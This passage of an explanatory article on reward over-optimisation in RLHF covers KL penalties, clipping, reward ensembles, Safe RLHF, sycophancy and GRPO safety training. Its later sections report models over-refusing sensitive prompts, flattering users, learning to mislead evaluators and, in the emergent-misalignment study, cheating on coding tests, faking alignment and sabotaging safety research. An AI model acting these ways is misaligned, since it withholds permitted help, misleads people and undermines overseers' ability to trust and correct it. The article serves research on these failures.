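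Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-$n$, this is $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For PPO, it is $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

For example, if PPO had invented coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain would peak at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, then fall to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at 148. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew at a roughly steady rate. If $d$ rises by 0.01 per step, quality peaks after about 450 steps and the gain is gone after about 1,220. If a tighter clip halves the pace without changing the curve, the peak comes after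 about 900 steps and is no higher, and a long enough run still loses the whole gain.

One of the paper's test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a proxy with 12 million weights, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. However, results from single prompts are noisy, and the best of 30,000 answers scored well on both.

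Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation, and their $\beta$ fell smoothly with size. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The experiment can't detect errors in the gold model itself, such as scores that don't match what people want.

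*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists a clip range of 0.2 for all its PPO experiments. Over-optimisation still occurred in them, so ordinary clipping didn't prevent it.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that distance. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, without a matching gain in gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

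Stopping training early can help. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of RLHF, PPO training ran for 390 steps, but performance typically peaked very early. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that a PPO model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell sharply late in training. A KL penalty made the win rate much steadier but limited how high it could rise.

Later experiments reproduced the rise and fall, including one in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) with a proxy of 1.3 billion weights and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The evidence on the penalty looks more mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge model. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. But in *Reward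 Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

The improvement in win rate is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result. If a run goes past the peak in quality, a stronger penalty will leave the final policy closer to that peak, as stopping early would. To overturn their result, an experiment would have to show that the penalty gives better quality at the same KL divergence.

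*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the path training takes can affect quality even when theory predicts the same end point. It tested training in stages, resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each stage. The optimal policy for each stage multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. After $k$ stages the factor is $e^{kR/\beta}$, the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. With resets, the proxy reward was roughly in the range that single-stage training reached, but the true reward was significantly higher.

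### Could the clip range change the peak?

If over-optimisation depends on the path the policy takes during training, clipping might do more than slow training down. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's objective implicitly penalises distance from the old policy, which makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. In their experiments, this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they couldn't explain why. They plotted the clip fraction but didn't vary the clip range.

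Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter either. None of them isolates the clip range by changing it alone, training against a learned reward model and measuring quality separately. The nearest ones each lack some part of that test:

- *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the clip range from 0.02 to 0.2 in three games. It measured exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against the trained policy. In one game, a PPO-style method called VRPO had an exploitability of 0.081 at the tightest setting and 0.238 at the loosest. But the games supply true rewards, so there was no proxy to over-optimise.
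- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) varied the KL coefficient and the number of passes over each batch, while rewarding a model for its own certainty. A coefficient of 0.005 slowed the decline in performance without preventing it, and three passes instead of one didn't help. The reward didn't come from human preferences, and the clip range wasn't among the settings it varied.
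- Çağatan and colleagues compared clipping with CFPO in RLHF, but they changed the whole rule, and their policies had made different amounts of progress.

Repeating Gao and colleagues' method with different clip ranges and different numbers of gradient steps per batch could answer the question. If clipping only affects how fast the policy changes, plotting the gold score against KL divergence should give the same curve for every clip range. If a tighter clip range leads training through better policies, its curve should peak higher.

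### When a small KL divergence hides a large error

A KL penalty can also fail in theory to prevent over-optimisation, even if the policy stays very close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference policy has a $1/t^3$ chance of writing a response that scores above $t$. Responses above that threshold then score $1.5t$ on average. If training raises their total probability to $1/t$ and leaves the policy otherwise unchanged, they contribute $1.5t\times 1/t=1.5$ to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on the old and new probabilities of scoring above the threshold, as in DPPO's binary version. The table compares this divergence with the divergence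 in a light-tailed case, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$ and the high-scoring responses contribute slightly more than 1.

| Threshold $t$ | New share of responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same extra reward with almost no divergence by very rarely writing responses that the reward model vastly overrates. A larger share of these responses, such as $10/t$, would contribute 15 instead of 1.5, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero as the threshold $t$ rises. No fixed KL coefficient can prevent this. If people think these responses are no better than average, the reward has risen without any real improvement.

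Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound.

Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama model. A search for token sequences that Starling would overrate found one scoring 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the sequence was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so worse errors could still exist.

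Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for what Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on quality, so that the features it overrates also make responses worse. Length is a plausible example. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change" (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026).

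A KL penalty can do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without the penalty made the model cheat less. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 returned the model to its original mix of honest and cheating answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

A different limit, suggested in the LessWrong post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, would work against heavy tails. It caps how much the odds of any action can rise. In the example, a cap of ten times the reference policy's odds would let the probability of responses with rewards above 1,000 rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, and these responses would contribute only 0.000015 to the average reward. PPO's clip resembles such a cap, but it applies to single tokens and is set relative to the old policy instead of the reference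 policy, so the permitted increase compounds with every batch.

### Changing the reward

Other remedies make the reward harder to exploit without changing the update rule. The simplest is to cap the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, lowering the cap had a similar effect to strengthening the KL penalty. A cap also removes heavy tails, but it prevents the policy from learning about real differences in quality above the cap.

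Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose the five models give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all give another response 1.2. The first has the higher average, 1.4, because a single model overrates it. Two more conservative rules favour the second response. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9 for the first response and 1.2 for the second, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 1.08 and 1.2.

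Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, after flipping 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In PPO, the conservative rules combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation without notably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

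An ensemble's extra models take memory and computation, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* got similar gold scores with three separate networks and with one network that had three output heads. Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that policies still exploit such errors.

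Ono and colleagues use a single reward model and focus on the sign of the advantage. If the sign is wrong, training reinforces a bad response, and a clipped objective also applies the wrong clipping limit. For each response, their method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign, and gives less weight to responses where that change is small. The method had the highest win rate under a gold model in most of their tests.

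A pessimistic reward model, which is designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses, can reduce the need for a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO needed no penalty with such a model, but removing the penalty made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model.

Developers can also collect new preferences as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of responses it now scores. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances from each round add up to $d$, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, four rounds would add 2.5 at the distance where the score peaked with one round, more than doubling the gain.

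In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest, because over-optimised policies were hard to recover.

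*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with importance weights that adapt it to the current policy. On a summarisation task, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.7% under a gold model. With the correction, the win rate was 68.6% after two rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, though these figures come from a single random seed.

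More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt, the gain in quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ is no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

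With $p=0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 11.0, which would increase the largest possible gain by only 12%. The predicted effect of the amount of data matched experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, but Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of responses, not PPO. PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so developers can't set PPO's KL limit directly from this formula.

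## What do these methods do to safety?

Reward over-optimisation lowers the quality of answers in general. Safety research looks at particular failures, such as inventing facts, writing toxic text, helping with dangerous requests or agreeing with a user who is wrong. RLHF has made some of these rarer and others more common. Few studies compare optimisers while keeping the reward fixed, so most results reflect a whole training procedure and are weak evidence about clipping.

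### InstructGPT's truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues found that in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT added information of its own 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured toxicity with an automatic classifier. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training. Lower toxicity scores are better.

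| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, asked to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Almost all of the gain on TruthfulQA came after supervised fine-tuning. As with the preference results, the contractors' rankings entered training at the same stage as PPO, so they may have caused the gain rather than PPO. Some of the truthfulness also came from caution. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT gave truthful answers 82% of the time, but only 49% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

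InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the instruction. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be biased, its toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. The SFT model scored lower than GPT-3 with all three prompts. Human raters also found it the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that some of the continuations were very short or degenerate.

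This pattern makes sense for a model that has become better at following instructions, including bad ones. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so InstructGPT would answer a question about how to shoplift without getting caught. The contractors reversed that priority when they judged the final models.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests that measure how evenly a model divides its probability between paired sentences. A score of 1 means no preference. InstructGPT scored 0.737 on Winogender and 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.735 and 0.410. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT scored as more biased than GPT-3, with 0.696 against 0.796 on Winogender and 0.243 against 0.362 on CrowS-Pairs. However, a model can score lower because it is more certain of its choices, even if those choices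 don't follow a stereotype.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT's reward combined everything the contractors cared about. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response.

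Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. One trained only on helpfulness would usually give the higher score to the more harmful response in a red-teaming pair. Larger reward models combined the two goals better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

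The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also appeared in the policies. Bai and colleagues trained these with PPO and a KL penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts, so the policies had been optimized for harmlessness too much while they could still become more helpful.

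Having crowdworkers pick the more harmful response made this worse, because the data then showed what to avoid but rarely included an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues kept PPO and partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

Policies trained only for helpfulness were much easier to red-team than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful. RLHF also raised TruthfulQA scores in the larger models. The evidence on bias was less encouraging, as it was for InstructGPT. The models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their gender biases remained very similar to those of the underlying language models.

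### Safe RLHF

Developers who mix helpfulness and harmlessness data have to guess the right proportions. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm and adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training. Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" can rank above another response for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

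The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, $C$, with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first part is the usual comparison loss, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. The second part pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so that zero marks the boundary between them.

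The policy then maximises the expected reward, $J_R$, while keeping the expected cost within a limit:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The developers choose $d$. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or less. The limit applies to the average, so individual responses can still be unsafe.

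A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. Training raises $J_R-\lambda J_C$ by changing the policy, and updates the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If responses are too harmful on average, $J_C$ is positive and the penalty grows. Once they are safe enough, the penalty shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

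Each policy update uses PPO with a clip range of 0.1. The reward and the cost each have their own advantage estimate, and their relative weight depends on $\lambda$. Ignoring clipping, the combined advantage of a token is

$$\frac{\hat A_R-\lambda\hat A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a token has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +3. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1 changes the combined advantage from +0.33 to −1, so training makes the token less likely instead of more likely. The KL penalty is split evenly between the reward and the cost.

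The paper's formula for the clipped update has a flaw. It applies PPO's minimum to both the reward and the cost, but the minimum is meant for a quantity that training should increase, and training should decrease the cost. As a result, a token that makes responses more harmful loses its cost gradient if its probability has already risen by more than 10%, which is when it most needs correcting. Clipping also doesn't limit how far the cost term can push the token's probability down. Combining the reward and cost advantages first and clipping the result once would avoid the problem.

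Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's first Llama model, for three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means raters would prefer the new model to the original about 89% and 80% of the time. The gain in helpfulness shows that the model didn't become safer just by refusing everything. The second and third rounds added new red-teaming prompts, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

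A more controlled comparison used the responses from the first round. Crowdworkers gave each pair a single overall preference, and the researchers trained the policy with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 62% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged these separately. Both versions used PPO's clipped objective, so the difference in results came mostly from the labels and how training balanced them.

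The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. With weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, training over-optimised one goal and did worse on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, SafeDPO, that pursues the same constrained goal with supervised learning instead of clipped reinforcement learning.

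### Sycophancy

When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training prompts with false premises. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a common form of sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the researchers replied to correct answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

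"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though it raised a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

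Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also changed the reward by showing the reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, and best-of-$n$ sampling then selected more truthful responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ weights responses by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward. When a user is wrong, sycophancy therefore increases if the average of this factor is higher for responses that agree with the user than for responses that correct them.

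Under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives, but strong optimisation can reverse this. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 2, so agreeing responses average only 0.2. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=2$, the best policy agrees about 19% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, it agrees 98% of the time, because the high scores of the few charming responses then matter much more. With the same reward model, sycophancy can therefore rise or fall depending on how far training moves the policy.

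Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. Because best-of-$n$ sampling uses no gradient, probability ratio or clip, the reward model's errors can produce sycophancy even without clipped policy-gradient training.

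The theory also gives the smallest correction to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, so it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues didn't test it in training.

Most sycophancy may begin outside preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. These models learned from preferences through DPO or the related method APO, not PPO. The table shows the three models' average sycophancy scores, calculated from the paper's results.

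| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points in four of nine comparisons, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest increase late in training came from OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues don't explain why rewarding correct answers would have this effect, and the reason isn't obvious.

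These results weaken the usual claim that RLHF creates sycophancy, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. In all three families' preference data, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Much of the SFT data also came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training, so sycophancy could have entered that way. All three models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

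### Persuasive errors and cheating that spreads

Human evaluators can reward wrong answers when they don't notice the mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies this problem on question-answering and programming tasks. After ordinary RLHF, the models became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right, but not better at the tasks. This behaviour emerged from standard training, whereas earlier experiments had prompted models to deceive or trained them on deliberately flawed data.

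The study compared models before and after RLHF but did not compare optimisers. It attributes its results to the feedback. If evaluators approve of a convincing error, the reward model learns to score such errors highly, and any effective optimiser can then make them more common.

Anthropic researchers reported a different danger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do harmful things that the tests had never rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and sabotaging safety research. Standard RLHF safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary chats but left it misaligned on some agentic tasks.

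Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. Only the instruction changed, while the reward and the optimiser stayed the same, so what the model learned from the reward evidently depended on how training presented cheating.

### Is it the reward or the update rule?

On one reading of the evidence, the reward determines safety, and optimisers differ mainly in how quickly and how far they increase that reward. Dai and colleagues kept PPO and got much safer responses by separating the labels. Sharma and colleagues kept best-of-$n$ sampling and got more truthful answers by changing the reward model's input. The same methods can remove a model's safety training if the reward favours harmful answers.

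The opposing view is that the update rule also affects safety, because many policies can earn the same reward yet behave differently in other situations. Testing this directly would require training models with PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same preferences, then comparing how often they refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones (over-refusal) and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training. The closest recent evidence comes from comparisons between versions of GRPO.

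A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward, which is a particular weakness in safety training. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the model responds safely to a prompt 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight responses would contain only safe ones.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to recover this lost signal and to train safety and usefulness separately. The table gives its results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

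| Measure | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety error | 16.12% | 6.27% |
| Over-refusal | 25.60% | 0.40% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 63.33% | 67.94% |

The modified method improved on all three measures, so it didn't reduce harm merely by refusing more often. None of the three other GRPO variants, which included general remedies for groups with no useful advantages, had a lower average safety error than GRPO. This suggests that changing how the algorithm calculates advantages isn't enough by itself. But the successful version changed both the training signal and how the algorithm uses it, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the reward or the update rule matters more.

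The role of the update rule is clearer in research on forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) examines why models lose less of their earlier ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses. Another is that it can make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. To distinguish between these explanations, the study trained models on science questions with four methods.

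| | Learns only from good examples | Also learns from bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 or 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed examples | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The methods that used the model's own responses retained more of its earlier knowledge, whether or not they learned from bad examples. They also reached the same performance on the new task with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and this divergence predicted how much a model forgot.

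The source of the training responses can affect how far a model moves from its old policy. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers but keeps A and B in the same proportion, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the new policy's answers, is $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$. If supervised training teaches the model to give only B, the model is also always correct, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$.

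*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Clipping doesn't seem necessary for this benefit, because plain REINFORCE, which has no clip, also retained earlier knowledge. The benefit may not fully extend to safety, since a model could remember facts and skills but stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests safety more directly. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as Alpaca's general instructions, can weaken a model's safeguards. The paper's method changes the RLHF objective to favour policies whose safety reward stays high when later training changes them slightly. With a suitable setting, Mistral and Qwen models kept more of their safety reward during fine-tuning on Alpaca than with other settings.

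Two policies can have similar safety scores at the end of RLHF but differ in how well those scores survive further training. Weakening the KL penalty during safety training helped the method find more durable policies. A policy that stays closer to its reference model isn't necessarily safer in the long run, because the reference may lie in a region where small changes undo its safeguards.
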